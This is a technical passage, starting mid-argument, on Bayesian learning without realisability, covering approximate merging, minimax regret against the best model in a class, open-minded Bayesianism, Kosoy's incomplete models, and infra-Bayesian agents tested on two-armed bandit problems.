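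No such approximation exists for merging over the infinite future, because a coin with a heads probability of 0.4999 is still at distance 1 from a fair one. Shalizi calls distances of this kind "irritatingly abrupt". A weaker condition is enough for an agent that discounts the future, because errors in value depend almost entirely on the distance up to the planning horizon, as Leike and colleagues show. If a model's probabilities for the next observation and reward are never wrong by more than δ, after any history and action, then its value for any policy is wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.01, and an agent that plans with this model alone loses at most 0.02.

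An agent with several models may not keep using one that is close to the truth. In the earlier example, a room gives the agent a reward of 0.1 per step, and leaving is permanent and actually leads to a reward of 1 per step. This time there is also a lamp that flashes with probability 0.5 at each step. One model predicts the outside reward correctly but gives the lamp a 0.51 probability of flashing, so its probabilities are never off by more than 0.01. Another has the lamp's probability exactly right but predicts a reward of 0 outside.

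While the agent stays in the room, the flashes slowly add evidence against the close model, and its weight shrinks exponentially. If the close model starts with a weight of one in a million, a Thompson sampler has a more than 80 per cent chance of never drawing it and so never leaving the room. If the true model were in the class with the same starting weight, the agent would eventually leave with probability 1. The pessimistic agent has the same problem, because it has to draw the close model before it asks a mentor who would leave.

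Neither Leike and colleagues nor Cohen and Hutter prove approximate versions of their theorems. The lamp example shows that having one close model in the class would not be enough. An approximate theorem would also have to exclude other models that fit the agent's experience slightly better but are badly wrong about actions it has not tried.

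## Guarantees from weaker assumptions

Besides requiring only a model close to the truth, researchers have weakened realisability by lowering the standard the learner has to meet, letting people add hypotheses later, or using hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

### Competing with the best available model

Vituri and Feder lower the standard. The learner has a class of models Θ, but the data come from some distribution φ in a wider class Φ. The learner only has to predict about as well as θ*, the model in Θ with the lowest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from φ. If Q is the learner's distribution over sequences x of n symbols, then

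regret = E[ log₂( θ*(x) / Q(x) ) ], averaged over the sequences that φ produces

The minimax regret, measured in bits, is the smallest regret that a predictor can guarantee for every φ in Φ. Ryabko's non-realisable problem is only whether a good predictor exists.

One might expect this cost to rise steeply as Φ gets larger. A formula for it shows why it usually doesn't:

minimax regret = the largest value, over all priors on Φ, of (information that n symbols give about φ) − (average divergence of φ from θ*)

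The second term lowers the regret when φ is far from Θ, because θ* then predicts badly too and is easy to match. The hardest cases therefore lie in Θ or very near it. For example, if Θ contains the coins with biases from 0.25 to 0.75, allowing the true bias to be anything from 0 to 1 raises the minimax regret for predicting the thousandth flip by only about 0.2 per cent.

The predictor that achieves the minimum is a mixture over Φ, so it uses models outside Θ, which a Bayesian agent with the model class Θ can't do. In the coin example, the predictor's worst-case regret is about 0.3 bits higher than if the true bias were between 0.25 and 0.75, however many flips it sees. Over 1,000 flips, this is about 3.3 bits instead of 3.0. For many smooth classes, including coins and finite-memory processes, the long-run difference is at most about 0.72 bits per parameter, even if Φ contains every possible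 distribution.

To predict almost as well as the best model in its class, a learner needs a prior suited to that aim. Suppose the class contains coin biases from 0.25 to 0.75, but the coin always lands tails. Over 1,000 flips, a learner with a smooth prior has a total log loss about 9 bits higher than that of the best bias in the range. To reduce this gap, the learner must put extra weight on the ends of the range.

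For some classes, the extra regret is much larger. In one example, each observation is an infinite list of noisy measurements. Only the first measurement's average varies across the models in Θ, while in Φ the later averages can also shift by small amounts that halve from one measurement to the next. The regret grows like log n if the truth is in Θ, but like (log n)² if it can be anywhere in Φ, because so many distributions lie just outside Θ. The regret per observation still goes to zero.

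These results do not assume realisability, but they only compare the learner with θ*, which may itself predict badly, as the fair coin does when the flips alternate.

### Adding hypotheses along the way

A learner with a poor model class could try to improve it by adding hypotheses. Bayes' rule has no step for this, so the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed extra rules, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. The rules determine how the learner includes new hypotheses that people suggest as the data come in. They don't cover how people think of hypotheses or when they should look for more.

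In the "silent" version, the learner can give a new hypothesis any posterior weight p, and it multiplies all the other weights by 1 − p. In the "hybrid" version, the learner reserves part of its prior for a catch-all that stands for everything nobody has thought of yet. A new hypothesis takes its prior weight from this reserve, and the learner then updates on all the old data as if the hypothesis had been there from the start.

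If the new hypotheses eventually stop, the learner becomes an ordinary Bayesian, and its predictions merge with those of the true hypothesis, provided someone has proposed it. If they never stop, convergence can fail, as de Heide (2021) proves in *Bayesian learning*. In the silent version, convergence fails easily. Suppose a coin is fair and the fair-coin hypothesis is already in the class. If people keep proposing hypotheses that assign probability 1 to heads on the next flip, and the learner gives each a weight of 0.6, its probability of heads keeps returning to at least 0.6.

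The hybrid version limits the total weight of all newcomers, but even a tiny reserve can prevent the learner's forecasts from converging to the truth. Suppose the fair coin has a prior weight of 0.998 and the reserve is 0.002. After twenty flips, somebody proposes a hypothesis that gives probability 1 to exactly those twenty flips, gives heads 0.9 on the next flip, and treats the coin as fair from then on. It gets a prior weight of 0.001 from the reserve. The fair coin gave the data a probability of about one in a million, so the newcomer's posterior weight is above 99.9 per cent, and the learner's probability of heads jumps to about 0.9. Twenty flips later, another such hypothesis with a prior weight of 0.0005 has the same effect. This can go on forever, since halving the prior weight each time never exhausts the reserve, and the forecasts then never converge to 1/2.

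This does not contradict the merging theorem, even though the true hypothesis is in the class throughout. The theorem applies to a class fixed before the data arrive, but here people choose each hypothesis after seeing the data it has to explain.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends giving a new hypothesis H the prior weight 2^(−K(H)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, and then updating on the old evidence. This penalises overfitting, because a hypothesis that lists twenty random coin flips takes about twenty extra bits to describe, so its prior weight falls by about as much as its fit to the data improves. But no program can compute K, so in practice somebody has to estimate the weight.

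The repair in de Heide is a "forward-looking" learner, which gives a new hypothesis no extra weight for fitting old data. It treats the hypothesis's forecasts as identical to the learner's own up to the point when the hypothesis was introduced. In the example, the first new hypothesis then gets a posterior weight of about 0.1 per cent and raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to only 0.5004.

The theorem for this learner assumes that a fixed rule determines, from the data so far, which hypotheses people propose and what weights they get. The rule can be arbitrary, and the learner doesn't have to know it. Once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, the learner's next-symbol forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The proof multiplies the learner's successive forecasts to get a single distribution over sequences, and shows that this distribution contains a grain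 of truth. The usual regret bound then applies from when the true hypothesis is proposed, with the prior weight it receives at that point.

The drawback is that evidence which inspired a hypothesis doesn't count in its favour. A scientist who finds a law that explains a century of records would have to wait for new data to confirm it. The learner also still needs the true hypothesis at some point, so realisability has to hold eventually, though not at the start. The theorem gives no guarantee for the time before it holds.

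### Hypotheses that leave things open

The approaches so far use hypotheses that give a probability to everything the learner might observe. An incomplete model describes only some features of the world. For example, the model "every second bit repeats the one before" gives no probabilities for the other bits.

Vanessa Kosoy represents an incomplete model as the set of all probability distributions that satisfy it. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. For the next bit, the set gives a range of allowed probabilities. In the example, this range is a single number, 0 or 1, at an even position and everything from 0 to 1 at an odd position.

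Kusum describes a theorem by Kosoy about countable families of incomplete models. If the family meets some conditions, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model in the family that is true of the data. The distance between two distributions here depends on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

The same paper proves a more specific result with an error bound. It concerns the Solomonoff predictor with a reflective oracle, which also learns patterns that fix only certain bits. The new theorem allows a rule to give just a range, such as "after two heads, the probability of heads is between 0.6 and 0.8". Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the nearest allowed probability, or zero if the forecast is in the range. If a program can compute the ranges and the true process always respects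 them, then

E[ d₁² + d₂² + … ] ≤ 0.35 · ( K(rule) + C )

where K(rule) is the length of the shortest program for the ranges and C is a constant. If K(rule) + C is 30 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,040 over all time. The rest of the process can be anything, even incomputable.

To prove this, Kusum compares the predictor with a copy that moves any forecast outside the range to the nearest end. If the range is 0.6 to 0.8 and the predictor forecasts 0.5, the copy forecasts 0.6. This change lowers the expected log loss by at least 0.02 nats, whichever probability in the range is the true one. As in the argument about selected bits, the copy is in the predictor's class because of the oracle, so dominance limits the copy's total advantage, and therefore the predictor's errors.

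This theorem still requires a true rule, but the rule can be much shorter than a full description of the world, and it doesn't have to cover the parts that no program can compute. But the forecasts may be arbitrary wherever the rule doesn't determine the probability. No program can compute the predictor either, because it needs the oracle.

Kusum's other main result about forecasts is that they are calibrated, whatever the sequence. This means that if the predictor keeps giving ones a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, say, the share of ones on those occasions approaches that range in the long run, provided that forecasts near its ends count for less. On a sequence that always continues with the less likely bit, calibration forces the forecasts towards 1/2, because a bit given a probability of 0.6 or more never comes next. But calibration alone doesn't show that a predictor has found the pattern,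 since a forecaster who always gives 1/2 on an alternating sequence is also calibrated.

### Choosing actions by the worst case

A range of probabilities may not be enough to choose an action. If all we know about a slot machine is that it pays with probability between 0.2 and 0.9, we can't calculate a single expected reward. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, represents such a range as a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest. An agent can also have several such sets as hypotheses, each with an ordinary prior weight. It then takes a policy's worst case within each set and averages these across the sets using the prior weights.

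The pessimistic agent also maximises a worst-case value, but it updates its models by Bayes' rule. With sets of distributions, Bayes' rule can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a lamp turns red or green with equal probability. If it is red, the agent chooses action A or B. If it is green, the agent has no choice to make. The agent considers two worlds possible and has no basis for giving them probabilities. The rewards are:

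| | Red, action A | Red, action B | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| World 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Before the lamp lights up, planning to take A has an expected reward of 0.5 in both worlds. Planning to take B has an expected reward of 0.2 in World 1 and 0.7 in World 2, so its worst case is 0.2 and the agent plans to take A. If the lamp then turns red and the agent stops considering the green case, the worst case is 0 for A and 0.4 for B, so it switches to B. An agent that always switches this way can guarantee only 0.2 from the start, although its original plan guaranteed 0.5.

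Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how the infra-Bayesian update prevents this. Each member of the set consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a reward function f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b

The agent starts with λ = 1 and b = 0 for both worlds. When it sees red, it keeps only the red part of each distribution, which has probability 0.5, and adds the expected reward from the green part to the offset. The offset becomes 0 for World 1 and 0.5 for World 2. Action A is then worth 0.5 in both worlds, while B is worth 0.2 in World 1 and 0.7 in World 2. These are the values from before the lamp turned red, so the agent still takes A. (A final step rescales the values without changing their order.)

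A Bayesian agent doesn't need the offset because it averages over the worlds, so the lost green branch would add the same amount to the value of every action. When the agent takes a minimum instead, the lost branch can change which world is the worst case. The drawback of this consistency is that rewards the agent can no longer receive affect what it does. In World 2, it takes A and gets no reward, although B would have given it a reward of 0.4 in either world.

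### Experiments with two slot machines

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only small problems without states, where its actions don't change the situation it faces next. When they gave it a single distribution and ordinary prior weights, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four tests with two slot machines.

In another test, the first machine paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could choose new probabilities within these ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret is 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always plays the first machine. Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities.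 Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with an even prior over the allowed values would also have chosen the second machine.

The agent also handled Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions. A predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and an open box always contains 1. Taking only the closed box is better than taking both if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent chose correctly both above and below this threshold. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

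In the most informative experiment, the agent chose between two machines, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which was which. In "risky" worlds, the machine that paid more often was a trap that sometimes made the agent lose 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to risky worlds, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated "safe" and "risky" worlds as possible without assigning them probabilities. The greedy agents always chose the machine with the higher estimated value. The table gives regret over a whole run, in units of reward.

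| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
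| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regrets imply runs of 100 plays and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each time the agent plays the trapped machine. A Bayesian agent that thinks only 1 per cent of worlds are risky therefore expects catastrophes to reduce its reward by 0.1 per play. The better machine gives 0.4 more reward, so the agent keeps playing it, usually until a catastrophe happens.

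The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than this, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. When nearly all worlds are safe, its median regret is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. In the median run, it plays the worse machine 99 times out of 100. It avoids the better machine, so it gets hardly any evidence that the better machine is safe. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret bounds are still linear.

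Realisability holds in this experiment, because even the Bayesian agents with the wrong prior give the true risky world a weight of about 0.5 per cent. Their problem is the weights, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the true world is missing from the model class. A test of the theory's main purpose would need a world that no Bayesian model in the class describes but some partial hypothesis describes correctly.

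### What the agent still has to assume

An infra-Bayesian guarantee assumes that at least one hypothesis in the class is true, meaning that its set contains the true environment μ. This is weaker than ordinary realisability because the hypothesis can be partial. Designers can ensure that the assumption holds by including the hypothesis that anything may happen. But the worst case under that hypothesis is a reward of 0 whatever the agent does, so the guarantee is worthless. A hypothesis that rules out more can guarantee a higher reward, but is more likely to be false.

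Partial hypotheses don't solve the problem of traps either. An ordinary environment is a partial hypothesis with one distribution in its set, so a class of partial hypotheses can still contain the two worlds in which the first action fixes all later rewards, and no agent can guarantee low regret in both.

Even a true hypothesis guarantees an agent only the value it can achieve in the worst case the hypothesis allows. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and its only hypothesis is that every second bit repeats the one before. It can guarantee an average of 0.75 per bit by getting all the even bits right and guessing the odd ones at random. If the odd bits are always 1, a better agent could earn 1 per bit, but an agent that keeps guessing them at random still meets the guarantee.
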